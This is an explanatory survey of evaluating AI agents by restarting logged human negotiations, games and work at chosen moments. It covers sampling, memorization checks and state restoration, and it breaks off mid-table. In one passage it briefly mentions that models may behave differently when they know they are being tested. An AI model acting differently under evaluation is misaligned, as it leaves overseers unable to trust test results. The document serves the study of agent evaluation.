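# Evaluating AI agents by branching from logged human games, negotiations and work

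## What the method does and the terms it uses

Branching from logged human decisions is a way to evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) agents, programs that take a series of actions toward a goal. An evaluator takes a record of people playing a game, negotiating or doing a job, stops it at a chosen moment, and gives the next decision to an agent. The evaluator then compares the agent's action with the person's. Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from rewards. Researchers in that field have long had to evaluate one decision-maker using data that another produced.

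### A price negotiation

Suppose a log records a seller asking $1,000 for a used camera. An experienced buyer offers $800, the seller says $900, and they settle at $850. An evaluator stops the log just before the buyer's first offer, shows an agent the listing and the $1,000 price, and asks for an offer. The agent offers $700.

The figures are invented, but people do bargain this way. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2018) studied more than 25 million negotiations on eBay. Sellers' most common first counteroffer was halfway between the list price and the buyer's offer, as $900 is here. Buyers' first offers averaged 61% of the list price, so even $700 is a fairly generous opening. An agent could also plausibly open lower than a person. In one experiment in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), buyer and seller could exchange only numbers, and any price from $225,000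 to $235,000 suited both. Language models playing the buyer opened at the very bottom of that range, while human buyers opened near the middle.

The agent's choice is not literally the same as the buyer's. But an evaluator would probably count $795 as the same offer as $800, and might hesitate over $750, so somebody has to decide how close two offers must be to count as the same.

By offering $700, the agent changed what the seller was responding to, and the log contains only the seller's reply to $800. The reply to $700 could have been different. Backus and colleagues report that eBay sellers accepted 33% of first offers, countered 27% and declined 40%, and that the answer depended heavily on the amount. Among offers near half the list price, those higher by a tenth of the list price were roughly nine percentage points more likely to be accepted immediately.

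Whether $700 was a better offer than $800 depends on how the seller would have responded. If both sides kept splitting the difference, the seller would counter at $850 and the two would settle at $775, which saves the buyer $75. If the seller took offense and left, the buyer would have no camera. Experienced eBay buyers did pay less for used goods, so the human's experience is some evidence for $800, but it doesn't make $800 the right answer. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) describes a model buyer that offered $350, received a counteroffer of $375, and then lowered its offer. Few people would do that, but the deal closed anyway. The seller was also a language model, though, and the paper warns that such moves might stall against a human, so the verdict on an unusual choice can depend on who the other party is.

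### Terms and notation

A *trajectory* is the ordered record of what a decision-maker observed and did in one episode. In symbols, τ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …), where each o is an observation and each a is an action. For the buyer, o₀ is the listing at $1,000, a₀ is the $800 offer, o₁ is the $900 counteroffer, and so on until the deal.

The outcome recorded for a negotiation can depend on where the log ends. On the Japanese marketplace Mercari, a seller accepts an offer by changing the posted price to match it. *Buyer Commitment in Bilateral Bargaining* (2026) found that in 37.4% of such cases the buyer never completed the purchase. A log that stopped at acceptance would count these uncompleted purchases as sales.

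The *state* at step t, written sₜ, is everything about the world that affects what happens next. The *history*, hₜ = (o₀, a₀, …, oₜ), is what the decision-maker has seen and done so far. The seller's lowest acceptable price belongs to the state but not to the buyer's history. The *branch point* is the moment at which an evaluator stops the log, and the *prefix* is everything leading up to it. In the camera example, the prefix is just the listing and its price. A *branch* is what happens from the branch point on, with the agent acting.

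A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, for choosing the next action. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write it as π(a | s) when the choice depends on the state, and also allow policies that depend on the observations so far. The second kind is the useful one here, and is written π(a | h), the probability of taking action a after history h. The *behavior policy* is the one that produced the log, here the human buyer's, and the *evaluation policy* is the one being tested, here the agent's.

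The human and the agent may not have the same information. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments* (2019) covers logs in which the original decision-maker used information that the evaluated policy cannot see. Our buyer may have seen the same camera in a shop window for $870. If so, the buyer chose $800 in response to a price that isn't in the prefix, and the agent faced a slightly different decision.

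The *value* of a history, V(h), is the average result of continuing from h under a given policy. The value of an action, Q(h, a), is the average result of taking action a after history h and then continuing under a given policy. For example, $700 was a better choice than $800 if Q(h, $700) is larger than Q(h, $800).

The log doesn't contain enough information to determine whether $700 or $800 is the better opening offer. Suppose the camera is worth $950 to the buyer and a failed negotiation is worth nothing. If an $800 opening leads to a sale at $850, the buyer gains $100. If a $700 opening leads to a sale at $775, the buyer gains $175. With those prices, $700 is the better offer as long as its chance of a sale is more than four-sevenths of the chance for $800. For instance, if 80% of $800 openings end in a sale, $700 is better when more than about 46% of $700 openings do. The log records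 only that one $800 offer led to a sale, which isn't enough to estimate either percentage. On eBay, only 45% of negotiations ended in agreement.

Q also depends on who bargains after the first offer. If the agent plays on after $700 and the human plays on after $800, the comparison mixes the effect of the opening offer with the effects of every later move. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for language models that answer questions by searching documents. At a saved decision point, the method restores the search tools to their earlier state, runs the model's chosen action and an alternative, and has the same frozen model finish both branches. The average difference in final score then measures the effect of that one decision, relative to the available alternatives and with that particular model finishing. An evaluator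 who wants to measure the agent's overall ability would instead let the agent finish its own branch.

### Counterfactual replay

*Counterfactual replay* means re-running a logged episode with one thing changed. Here that thing is the decision-maker, but usage varies. Meng and colleagues change a single action. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) keeps the agent and changes what a simulated customer says to it. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "counterfactual fork" instead and lets the experimenter change any one declared factor, including the agent's version. It reserves "replay" for running the same events from the same starting state, which should reproduce the recorded history exactly.

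Wang and colleagues caution that a replayed human record must not stand in for responses the human never gave. In the camera example, the evaluator therefore may not reuse the seller's $900 as an answer to $700. They also caution that a fork does not by itself show what caused a difference in outcome, because two runs from the same point can differ by luck. The usual remedy is a *control branch*, in which the original decision-maker continues from the same point so that the evaluator can see how much outcomes vary when nothing is changed. This is easy when the decision-maker was a model, but for a person's past purchase, such as the camera, the evaluator usually has only the logged outcome.

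### Three designs that people confuse

In **single-step comparison**, the agent sees the human's history up to each selected step and chooses one action, and the evaluator checks whether it matches what the human did. Evaluators usually summarize the results as an agreement rate. The method requires only a log and an agent, because nothing has to respond to the agent's action, and it takes about one model call per step.

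In *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply this design to recordings of people using Chinese phone apps. Their model predicts a tap or a swipe, the evaluator scores it against the recorded action, and the test moves on to the next recorded screen whether or not the prediction was right. They acknowledge that this involves two assumptions. Because the screens are static, the test treats the model as though it had stayed on the human's path. It also gives the model the human's history, which lacks the reasoning the model would have produced along the way. In a variant of the test, they put the model's own reasoning back into the history wherever its action matched the human's. This variant tracked live success more closely across six models, but Qu and colleagues still don't regard it as a substitute for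 live testing.

In the camera example, single-step comparison yields only "$700, not $800", which answers just the first of the three questions.

In **live continuation**, the agent keeps acting from the branch point in an environment that responds. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) used this method with Atari games, starting game-playing programs from positions that a professional player had reached. The evaluator needs a restorable state, a working environment and, where other people were involved, something to play their part. Each run produces a whole branch with a result, such as a camera bought for $775 or a seller who stopped replying. Running the branch repeatedly gives an estimate of value.

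This method requires many runs. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) needed about 900 to compare two modest language models on sets of 30 programming tasks, switching from one model to the other partway through.

Splicing the agent's choice into the log and reusing the logged steps that follow saves money, but those steps often differ from what would happen in a live run. Gonuguntla switched models partway through logged runs and found that when the switch came early, only 3% to 8% of the remaining logged steps matched the live run. Part of that gap was noise, since branches that kept the original model matched for only 27% of the remaining steps in one direction of switching and 74% in the other, but the switch still accounts for a large drop. These were logs of models, not people, but I would expect a human seller's logged replies to stop matching too.

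**Off-policy evaluation** estimates an agent's results from the log, without a new run. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes it as using many trajectories from a behavior policy to estimate the average result that a different policy would have obtained. For the camera, the evaluator would look through thousands of other negotiations for buyers who opened at about 70% of the asking price, and give their results more weight if the agent would make such offers more often than people do. This doesn't require a simulated seller, but it does require the probabilities with which the agent and humans choose each action, or good estimates of them. The log must also include enough people who did what the agent would do, because the evaluator has no results to reweight if no buyer opened that low.

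The answer also describes the policy's average result, so it can suggest that the agent's way of bargaining would do better than the humans' did without showing that $700 was wise for this camera. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *AGENT-RISK* that, in general, a log alone is enough only for episodes where the new policy acts exactly as the old one did. After the first difference, they write, an evaluator needs similar logged cases, a fresh run from a saved state, or a range of possible answers instead of a single one.

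People who confuse these designs usually run the easier single-step comparison and read its agreement rate as if it measured the outcome of a live continuation.

### Why start from human states

An evaluator could avoid all these difficulties by writing test scenarios from scratch and running the agent from the beginning. One argument against relying only on such scenarios is that they are less realistic. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, the industry's pre-release tests generally mix synthetic prompts, hand-written ones, and real ones that testers picked for being difficult or severe. Such a mix can show how a model copes under stress, but it is a poor guide to how the model behaves in ordinary use. OpenAI also argues that evidence based on real use is less distorted by models behaving differently because they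 are being tested.

People also get into situations that a test author is unlikely to think of. After a seller flatly declined their first offer, 37% of the eBay buyers made another. More than a third of the Mercari buyers whose offers succeeded then didn't buy. Simulated people tend to be better behaved, and Nakash and colleagues note that language models playing customers are usually too cooperative to be representative.

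A log also provides a human reference at every step, a choice to compare with the agent's, whereas a negotiation run from start to finish gives the evaluator only one price. The phone recordings of Qu and colleagues cover 16,080 tasks at an average of about five steps each, or some 80,000 human choices. The reference is only as good as the people in the log, and on many steps several choices may be equally sensible.

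Starting partway through can also save money. Nakash and colleagues compared 12 complete conversations with a mixture of 8 complete conversations and 4 branches from saved midpoints. Per 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) generated by the agent, the complete conversations exposed 13.6 failures and the mixture exposed 16.2. Reusing the early turns was only part of the reason, because the method also picked promising branch points and steered the simulated customer toward unusual replies. The saving also depends on how much of the episode comes before the branch point. An agent that takes over at the buyer's first turn, for example, still has to play the entire negotiation.

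### The main kinds of log

Game records list each player's moves and often contain enough to rebuild any position exactly. Negotiation transcripts range from real sales, such as those on eBay, to role-play. *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies* (2024) describes 6,682 role-played Craigslist-style dialogues in which each buyer received a target price. Screen recordings pair what a person saw with what the person did. *ElderBench* (2026) stores a screenshot, the underlying layout of the phone's interface and the action at each step, then merges several people's routes through a task so that the test does not depend on a single correct path. Commit histories from version-control tools preserve a project's code before and after each saved change, but not the false starts in between. Chat logs contain conversations between users and a deployed model, and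 OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes using such contexts to preview a new model. In these logs the human is the user, and the decision-maker that the evaluator replaces is the older model.

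## Choosing which logged moments to branch from

A log can contain thousands of possible branch points, but an evaluator can usually test only some of them. An agreement rate is an average over the moments the evaluator picked, so the same agent can score quite differently on the same log under different selection rules.

### Uniform, decisive and stratified samples

Uniform sampling, which OpenAI uses on chat logs, gives every logged moment the same chance of selection. The result estimates how often the agent makes the same choice as the person did, across the situations people got into. Long games count for more than short ones because they contain more moments. An evaluator who wants every game to count equally can pick a game at random, then a random moment within it.

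Many test sets filter out some moments and then treat the rest equally. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, a program that predicts human chess moves, and tested it on 884,049 positions from fast online games. The test set excludes the opening of each game, which a model can easily memorize, and everything after a player first drops below 30 seconds on the clock, when choices get noisier. Maia-3 correctly predicted 57.1% of the moves.

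*Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) compares Maia-3 with its own clock-aware model while loosening the filter in steps. With the full filter, Maia-3 scored 57.46% and the clock-aware model 57.88%, a gap of 0.42 percentage points. On all positions, including those from faster games, the scores were 55.45% and 56.79%, a gap of 1.34 points. Both gaps are correct, but they average over different kinds of chess. Readers may care about either, so it makes sense to report both filtered and unfiltered results where possible, as *UniMaia* (2026) does.

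Uniform sampling also uses much of the budget on moments that reveal little about skill. If a chess player has only one sensible reply, nearly any competent agent will find it. An evaluator can instead choose moments that seem decisive, as the Critical State Analysis protocol does for the board game Diplomacy. A few such moments can distinguish two agents that look the same on routine ones. But the score describes only those moments and depends on someone's opinion of which were decisive.

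With *stratified sampling*, an evaluator can study decisive moments closely and still estimate the average. The evaluator sorts all the logged moments into groups, or strata, samples each group at whatever rate is useful, and then weights the results by how common each group is in the log:

Â = Σₕ (Nₕ / N) · āₕ

Here N is the number of moments in the log, Nₕ is the number in stratum h, and āₕ is the agent's agreement rate among the moments sampled from that stratum. Equivalently, each sampled moment stands for Nₕ / mₕ logged ones, where mₕ is the number sampled from its stratum. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) proves that this kind of estimate is unbiased however the evaluator divides the sample among the strata, as long as it includes at least one randomly chosen moment from each.

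Suppose a log has 50,000 moments, of which 2,500 are decisive, and an agent agrees with people on 40% of the decisive moments and 80% of the rest. An evaluator who samples 500 of each and doesn't weight the two groups by their share of the log will report about 60% agreement. The weighted figure is 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 80% = 78%.

Oversampling the decisive moments makes the overall average less precise. With 500 decisive moments and 500 others, the standard error is about 2.2 points for the decisive moments and 1.7 points for the overall average. A uniform sample of 1,000 would have a standard error of 1.3 points for the overall average, but it would contain only about 50 decisive moments, and the standard error for those would be about 7 points.

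To get the most precise overall average, the evaluator would use Neyman allocation, which *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) recommends over more complicated schemes. It makes each mₕ proportional to Nₕσₕ, where σₕ is the standard deviation of scores within the stratum. In this example, only about 61 of the 1,000 sampled moments would be decisive, so the evaluator has to decide before sampling whether the overall average or the average for decisive moments matters more.

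### Decisive moments in televised Werewolf

In *Beyond Survival*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested language models on decisive moments from the party game Werewolf. A few players are secretly werewolves and kill someone each night. By day, everyone argues about who the werewolves are and votes to eliminate a player. Some villagers have special powers, such as the Seer, who can secretly check other players' identities.

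The dataset, WereBench, covers more than 80 games from the television program *Panda Kill*, with 48 players and over 100 hours of video. Annotators transcribed the speeches and reconstructed the votes and night events. They then highlighted moments when the game's most valuable player (MVP) did something pivotal, such as exposing a contradiction or turning a vote.

The evaluation method, WereAlign, is a single-step comparison from the viewpoint of the winning side's MVP. The model receives only the information that was public at that moment. In the speech part, it answers nine-option multiple-choice questions covering five abilities: inferring roles, choosing a strategy, reasoning about deception, persuading others, and judging the consequences of an action.

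Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the questions from examples that annotators wrote. The correct option generally paraphrases what the MVP went on to say or do. Gemini produced wrong options by solving an altered version of the situation, for example with a clue removed, or by reasoning with a deliberate bias, such as trusting a player for being friendly. People then checked the options. In one item, the MVP is a werewolf, and the correct answer is to hint in public that a fellow werewolf should reveal itself and end the day early. One wrong option is to split the vote and decide late.

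In the decision part, the model votes to eliminate a player, and the vote counts as correct if the MVP voted for the same player in that round. The model also lists the players it suspects, and the evaluators compare this list with the true roles. Song and colleagues tested 15 models, including these five:

| Model | Speech questions | Same vote as MVP | Opponents' roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.720 | 0.733 | 0.561 |
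| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.614 | 0.642 | 0.434 |
| GPT-5 | 0.603 | 0.618 | 0.616 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.602 | 0.782 | 0.580 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.317 | 0.364 | 0.496 |

Eight of the 15 models scored below 0.5 on speech. GPT-5-nano scored 0.317, well above the 0.11 expected from random guessing among nine options, though Song and colleagues describe its score as close to random. The models generally did better on persuasion than on deception or consequences.

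Gemini 2.5 Pro came first by a wide margin on the questions it had written. It was second on votes and fifth on roles, where it had not written the answers. It may be better at the speech tasks, but the questions may also suit its way of reasoning.

Some of the disagreement with the MVP seems to come from how other players talked. When Song and colleagues rewrote the speeches as neutral summaries, the combined decision score rose by almost 7% for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For the other four models they tested this way, the change ranged from −4.1% to +1.6%.

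Song and colleagues prefer this method to win rates because a player can decide poorly and still win with strong teammates. Survival time has a similar flaw, since a werewolf who contributes little can last a long time by echoing the villagers. They also object to scoring votes against players' true roles, because a good player sometimes votes deceptively. *Game Arena* (2026) instructs models playing Werewolf to aim for team victory rather than survival, since a villager may need to sacrifice themselves to expose a werewolf. But a team's victory doesn't show which player earned it, whereas WereAlign scores individual decisions.

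### The winner's choice as an answer key

Some of the objections to win rates also apply to treating a winner's choices as correct. Suppose a good vote leads to a win 60% of the time and a bad vote 40% of the time, and players vote well half the time. Then 40% of the winners voted badly, and an agent that always voted well would match the winner only 60% of the time. If players vote well 80% of the time, that figure rises to about 86%. Winners' choices are therefore a more reliable answer key when the players are skilled, as those on *Panda Kill* probably are, but some players will still vote badly and win by luck.

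*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) makes the same point about decisions in general. The outcome of a choice depends partly on things the decision-maker can't control, so an answer key based on outcomes can penalize a decision that was sound given what the person knew.

Here too, a weak player can win because of strong teammates, since a whole faction wins or loses together. Choosing the MVP rather than any winner helps, but the best player in a game can still cast a bad vote, and the answer key leaves out the decisions of an excellent player on the losing side. The MVP may also have acted on private information that the model never received, such as the result of a Seer's check.

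Hindsight can affect which moments the annotators mark. The program's host ends each episode with a recap that reveals everything, and Song and colleagues treat this commentary as a valuable source of ground truth. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, shows that knowing the outcome can change how people judge a decision. Respondents rated a physician's decision to go ahead with a risky heart operation on a scale from −3 to 3. The same decision received an average rating of 1.66 if the operation succeeded and 0.88 if the patient died.

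Pairs of annotators agreed almost perfectly on who was speaking and what had happened in the game. But that doesn't show that two annotators would highlight the same moments.

Hindsight also affects the answers. For strategy questions, the instructions to Gemini define the correct answer by what happened next in the game. For questions about consequences, the correct answer must be something that occurred, so a model that picks the most likely consequence is marked wrong if a less likely one followed.

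An evaluator could reduce these problems by showing annotators the log only up to each candidate moment, and by including moments from losing players. WereAlign currently measures how closely a model resembles successful players in their best moments, which is evidence of skill but doesn't show that the model chose well.

### People and work missing from the log

Weighting can correct for groups that the evaluator sampled too rarely, but not for groups that are missing from the log. A log of offers for the $1,000 camera, for example, leaves out everyone who saw the price and made no offer.

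Records of human work often leave out people who give up. The research organization METR measures the length of software tasks by how long skilled people take to complete them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) explains that these times come only from successful runs, partly because many people failed for reasons that wouldn't apply to a model, such as boredom. The pay scheme also encouraged people to guess or quit early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

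Dropping failed runs is defensible when measuring how long a task takes. But an evaluator who branched only from successful runs would mostly have the agent take over from people who knew what they were doing, and might miss the hardest tasks entirely. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), 29% of the 228 tasks in a later version had too few successful runs, so METR used a time supplied by an expert for those.

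Failures can make up a large share of the attempts. For *HumanoidToolBench* (2026), eight experienced operators controlled a simulated humanoid robot through 1,959 attempts to obtain 1,200 successful demonstrations. In 614 of the failed attempts, the robot at least lifted the tool, and the researchers kept the recording up to that point as an example of choosing a tool. Prefixes of episodes that ended badly can be useful to an evaluator in a similar way.

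*Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robotics datasets, finds that researchers frequently discard failed and nearly failed attempts, so robots trained on the remaining data get little practice at recovering from mistakes. A test built from such data also leaves out recovery, because the agent never has to take over when things are already going wrong.

Other work leaves no record. A decision made over the phone may appear in a project's history as a change with no recorded reason, and a team that drops a project may delete its files. The missing projects probably aren't typical, since they include ones that somebody decided, perhaps correctly, to stop. If the log contains only finished projects, an agent that wisely recommends abandoning one will always disagree with the human.

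### Memorized games

If a log is public, the agent may have trained on it. The agent could then match the human's move by recalling it, which would raise the agreement rate without any gain in skill. WereBench's games, for instance, come from YouTube and Bilibili.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) prove in *The Memorization Problem* that if a model has already seen an economic outcome, its answers alone can't show whether it is forecasting or remembering. They told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters up to 2010, 98.0% for later quarters within its training data, and 40% for quarters after its training data ended. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) also found that models couldn't reliably follow an instruction to ignore later information.

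Removing names also often fails. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the transcript of a company's earnings call with all names, numbers, places and dates masked. GPT-4o still identified the company as Ethan Allen and gave the correct quarter and year.

The evidence from games is less direct. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tested models on three sets of 500 positions. The first set contained familiar positions, each appearing at least 1,000 times in a public database of master games. For the second, the researchers played ten random moves per side and discarded any position found in the database. For the third, they placed pieces on the board at random. They measured, in hundredths of a pawn, how much each model's move lost compared with a chess engine's choice, and counted an illegal move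 as a loss of 1,000.

At its lowest reasoning setting, Gemini 3 Flash lost an average of 14 in the familiar positions, 207 after random moves and 729 with random placement. Claude Opus 4.6, with extended thinking off, lost 35, 434 and 830. These gaps could also have causes other than memory, because the unfamiliar positions differ in material and tactics. Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned without human games, had average losses ranging from about 4 to 54 across the three sets. More reasoning reduced losses, cutting GPT-5's by 85% after random moves. These models are no longer current, but the gaps are large enough that an evaluator should report results for well-known openings separately.

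Pleiss and colleagues also simulated 50 games using strong engine moves and found that positions missing from the database began to appear after about move nine. According to *UniMaia*, the usual chess filter removes the first ten plies, which is only five moves by each player, so many familiar positions probably remain. A later position from a public game may also be in the training data, along with the human's reply, even if it occurs in no other game.

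Evaluators can test for recall directly. *FlashAdventure* (2025) asked two models about specific situations in public adventure games. GPT-4o showed signs of prior knowledge or made things up on 3 of 10 questions, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no sign of prior knowledge. GPT-4o still played worse than Claude, so recalling facts about a game doesn't necessarily help an agent play it. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that a different prompt might bring out knowledge that the first one missed, so finding no sign of recall is only weak evidence that a model has no prior knowledge.

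Another check is to change the context and see whether performance suffers. *APeB* (2026) asked models to predict real purchases after replacing the shopper's history with a stranger's. Accuracy was close to its level with no history, while the correct history improved it substantially. This suggests that the models were using the history rather than just recalling which products go with which searches. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) measures how well a model recalls each outcome and tests whether its forecasts are more accurate where recall is stronger. For a game log, an evaluator could ask the agent to identify the game at each branch point and check whether agreement is higher when it identifies the game correctly.

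The most reliable way to avoid testing a model on events it may have seen in training is to use only events from after its training data ends. This is easy in online chess, where people play new games every day. Dziwniel and Lu tested two models on games from May 2026, after the training data of both had ended. It is much harder for televised games or long projects, where there may be very few usable records from after a recent model's training data ends.

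The evaluator may then have to use an older model. Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite finance studies that relied on versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a knowledge cutoff of September 2021. But newer models forecast better, as *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes, so the evaluator may learn little from an old model about the agents people want to evaluate. The evaluator could also train a new model only on text from before a chosen date, but the models in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) have just 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models.

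Evaluators don't need an old model if they use private logs that nobody has published or trained on, but outsiders can't easily check the results. Evaluators can also alter the situation, for instance by moving a chess piece, so that the remembered move no longer fits. But no human in the log faced the altered position, so evaluators must find people to play it or judge the agent's move in some other way.

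### Moments from the same game

Twenty moments from one game provide less information than twenty from different games, because moments from the same game share players and often a plan. An agent that misunderstands the plan may disagree with the human many times for that one reason.

Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variance in scores that lies between games rather than within them. If every game contributes B moments, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent moments by a factor called the *design effect*. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard approximation:

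design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

Suppose an evaluator tests 20 moments from each of 50 games, 1,000 in all, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the sample is equivalent to 1,000 / 4.8, or about 208, independent observations. If the agreement rate is 60%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±6.7 points, whereas assuming independence would give ±3.0 points. A group size of 20 and a ρ of 0.2 are realistic. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which studies the people that language models mention in their answers, had 20 answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.258, so its 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones.

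When games contribute different numbers of moments, an evaluator can calculate a clustered standard error directly from the scores, using a formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). But the formula tends to understate the uncertainty when there are few clusters, and *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters. The 50 games in this example barely meet that minimum. WereBench has more than 80 games but only 48 players, so it may have too few independent players if their habits carry over from game to game.

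Adding games increases the effective sample size much more than adding moments from the same games. With the same correlation, 1,000 moments drawn two per game from 500 games have a design effect of 1.2, which makes them equivalent to about 833 independent observations.

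## Restoring the logged state and running the branch

After choosing a branch point, an evaluator has to recreate the situation for the agent. A chess position can be restored from one line of text, but restoring a programmer's half-finished bug fix means rebuilding the files, installed software and running programs as they were at that moment. The evaluator then checks the restored state, gives the agent the person's history, lets the agent act, and runs a control branch from the same point to see how much results vary by chance.

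### Snapshots and re-execution

An evaluator can restore a logged state by loading a *snapshot*, a saved copy of the whole environment, or by starting a fresh environment and re-executing the recorded actions in order. People rarely save snapshots while playing or working, so human logs usually require re-execution.

*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) counts a restoration as successful if any fixed sequence of actions has the same distribution of results from the restored state as from the original, and exactly the same result if the environment involves no chance. Two states can look alike and still fail this test. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that selected Neptune in an astronomy program's list and pressed G to travel there. The 3D view didn't have keyboard focus, so the list jumped to Gonggong and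 the view stayed on Earth. The program's next response depends on focus, which can be hard to see in a screenshot.

A full snapshot preserves such details. Nguyen and colleagues built a system that, at each step, copies the memory and disk of a virtual machine (a simulated computer), loads the copies into several other machines, and tries a different action in each. Every branch gets its own copy, so changes in one can't affect another. The system also compares the starting screens before any branch acts. Of 237,709 states, 0.97% differed between the trial branch and the live machine. About 70% of the mismatches they inspected were changes in web pages, and the rest were differences in how programs ran. These snapshots were recent, but an evaluator working from a human log may have to restore a situation that is months old.

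The state of a conversation also includes more than its words. Nakash and colleagues save the agent's tools and memory along with the dialogue. If the agent has already canceled a customer's booking, for example, the booking has to stay canceled in every branch.

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restart coding agents from many points in failed runs to find where the chance of success fell. To restore a run's state, they repeat its recorded commands in a fresh container (an isolated software environment). After every command, they compare the output and the changed files with the recording. They use 26 rules to mask differences that don't matter, such as timestamps and temporary file names, and drop the whole run at the first remaining mismatch. They also save the container at intervals so that later branches can start from the nearest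 snapshot.

Only 70 of 94 runs (74%) passed. The others printed values that change between executions. Dropping those runs protects the comparison but also removes certain kinds of task from the sample, so an evaluator should report how many branch points failed and what they had in common.

The success rate of re-execution depends on how strict the check is. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla compared only return codes, the numbers that show whether a command succeeded or failed. The codes matched for 99.99% of 11,702 repeated actions, and 707 of 708 branches had no mismatch. But a command can succeed both times and print different text, so some of those branches might have failed a check that also compared the printed text.

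### Clocks, networks, random seeds and websites

Restoring a computer's files doesn't restore the time, so a program may read today's date or find that a login has expired. Tasks may also take longer than before. In one case from Nguyen and colleagues, installing Spotify took four seconds on the live machine and more than five on the copy, so screenshots taken after the same delay could differ. In a timed game, the agent also needs the time the human had left. Shen and colleagues similarly give each branch of a coding agent's run only the steps left in the original budget.

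Network connections are harder to restore because the other end is outside the evaluator's control. Nguyen and colleagues have to repair the network after loading a snapshot because the saved connections are no longer valid. According to *Planarian* (2026), which describes a system for saving and branching agent states, a remote service can have separate branches only if the service supports them. Otherwise, two branches that both edit an online calendar will edit the same calendar. Shen and colleagues avoid the problem by turning the network off, but many jobs need network access. Some evaluators use a model to simulate the responses of outside tools, but those responses may be inaccurate.

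Errors in restoring a program's random state can be easy to miss. Programs typically draw random numbers from a long sequence determined by a seed, so an exact restore must include the program's position in that sequence. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in an environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They took snapshots at 24 points, restored each one five times, and continued with a fixed script instead of a model. The five copies from each snapshot always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the random sequence, and saving it removed every difference.

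An evaluator would have missed this error by comparing the copies only with one another or by checking only the final grade, which was the same in every condition. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore recommend comparing the restored run with the original and publishing the rate of agreement. With a human log, the evaluator can re-execute all the person's actions and check whether they produce the recorded result. *Same Weights, Different Robot* (2026) applies this check to recorded robot demonstrations in a simulator. In each of four sets of 30 successful demonstrations, between 23 and 28 succeeded again. The researchers used only those in their experiments, so that later failures would reflect what they had changed.

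Websites are probably the worst case for restoring a logged state. For *Mind2Web* (2023), paid annotators demonstrated more than 2,000 tasks on 137 real sites. *WebCanvas* (2024) revisited 780 of these tasks and found that 96 no longer applied. A year later, *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) sampled 650 and found that 47% were either impossible to complete or had outdated demonstrations. Phone and desktop apps change too. *ViBR* (2026) started with 75 screen recordings of software bugs and could reproduce only 38 by hand.

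Saved copies of web pages don't change, but Xue and colleagues point out that an agent using them can follow only the annotator's path. Saved pages therefore suit single-step comparison much better than live continuation. For live sites, *PersonaTrail* (2026) replays the recorded browsing before each round of evaluation to find tasks that have stopped working.

### *The Replay Gap*

Gonuguntla's August 2026 study is the most direct test of how long a log stays valid after the decision-maker changes. It concerns model routers, which save money by sending easy work to cheaper models. Researchers often evaluate routers from logs, assuming that a model's recorded results still apply when that model takes over partway through a task.

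The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with automatic tests. Gonuguntla let one of two small models, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-14B, work on each task for up to 50 steps, then branched each run 30% and 70% of the way through. At each point, Gonuguntla re-executed the earlier commands in a fresh container, gave the model the recorded messages, and let it continue. One branch switched to the other model, and a control branch kept the original.

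The table shows how much of the remaining log stayed valid, measured as the share of steps before the branch first issued a command different from the logged one.

| Switch | Branch point | Still valid in control branch | Still valid after switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large model | 30% | 27.3% | 3.2% |
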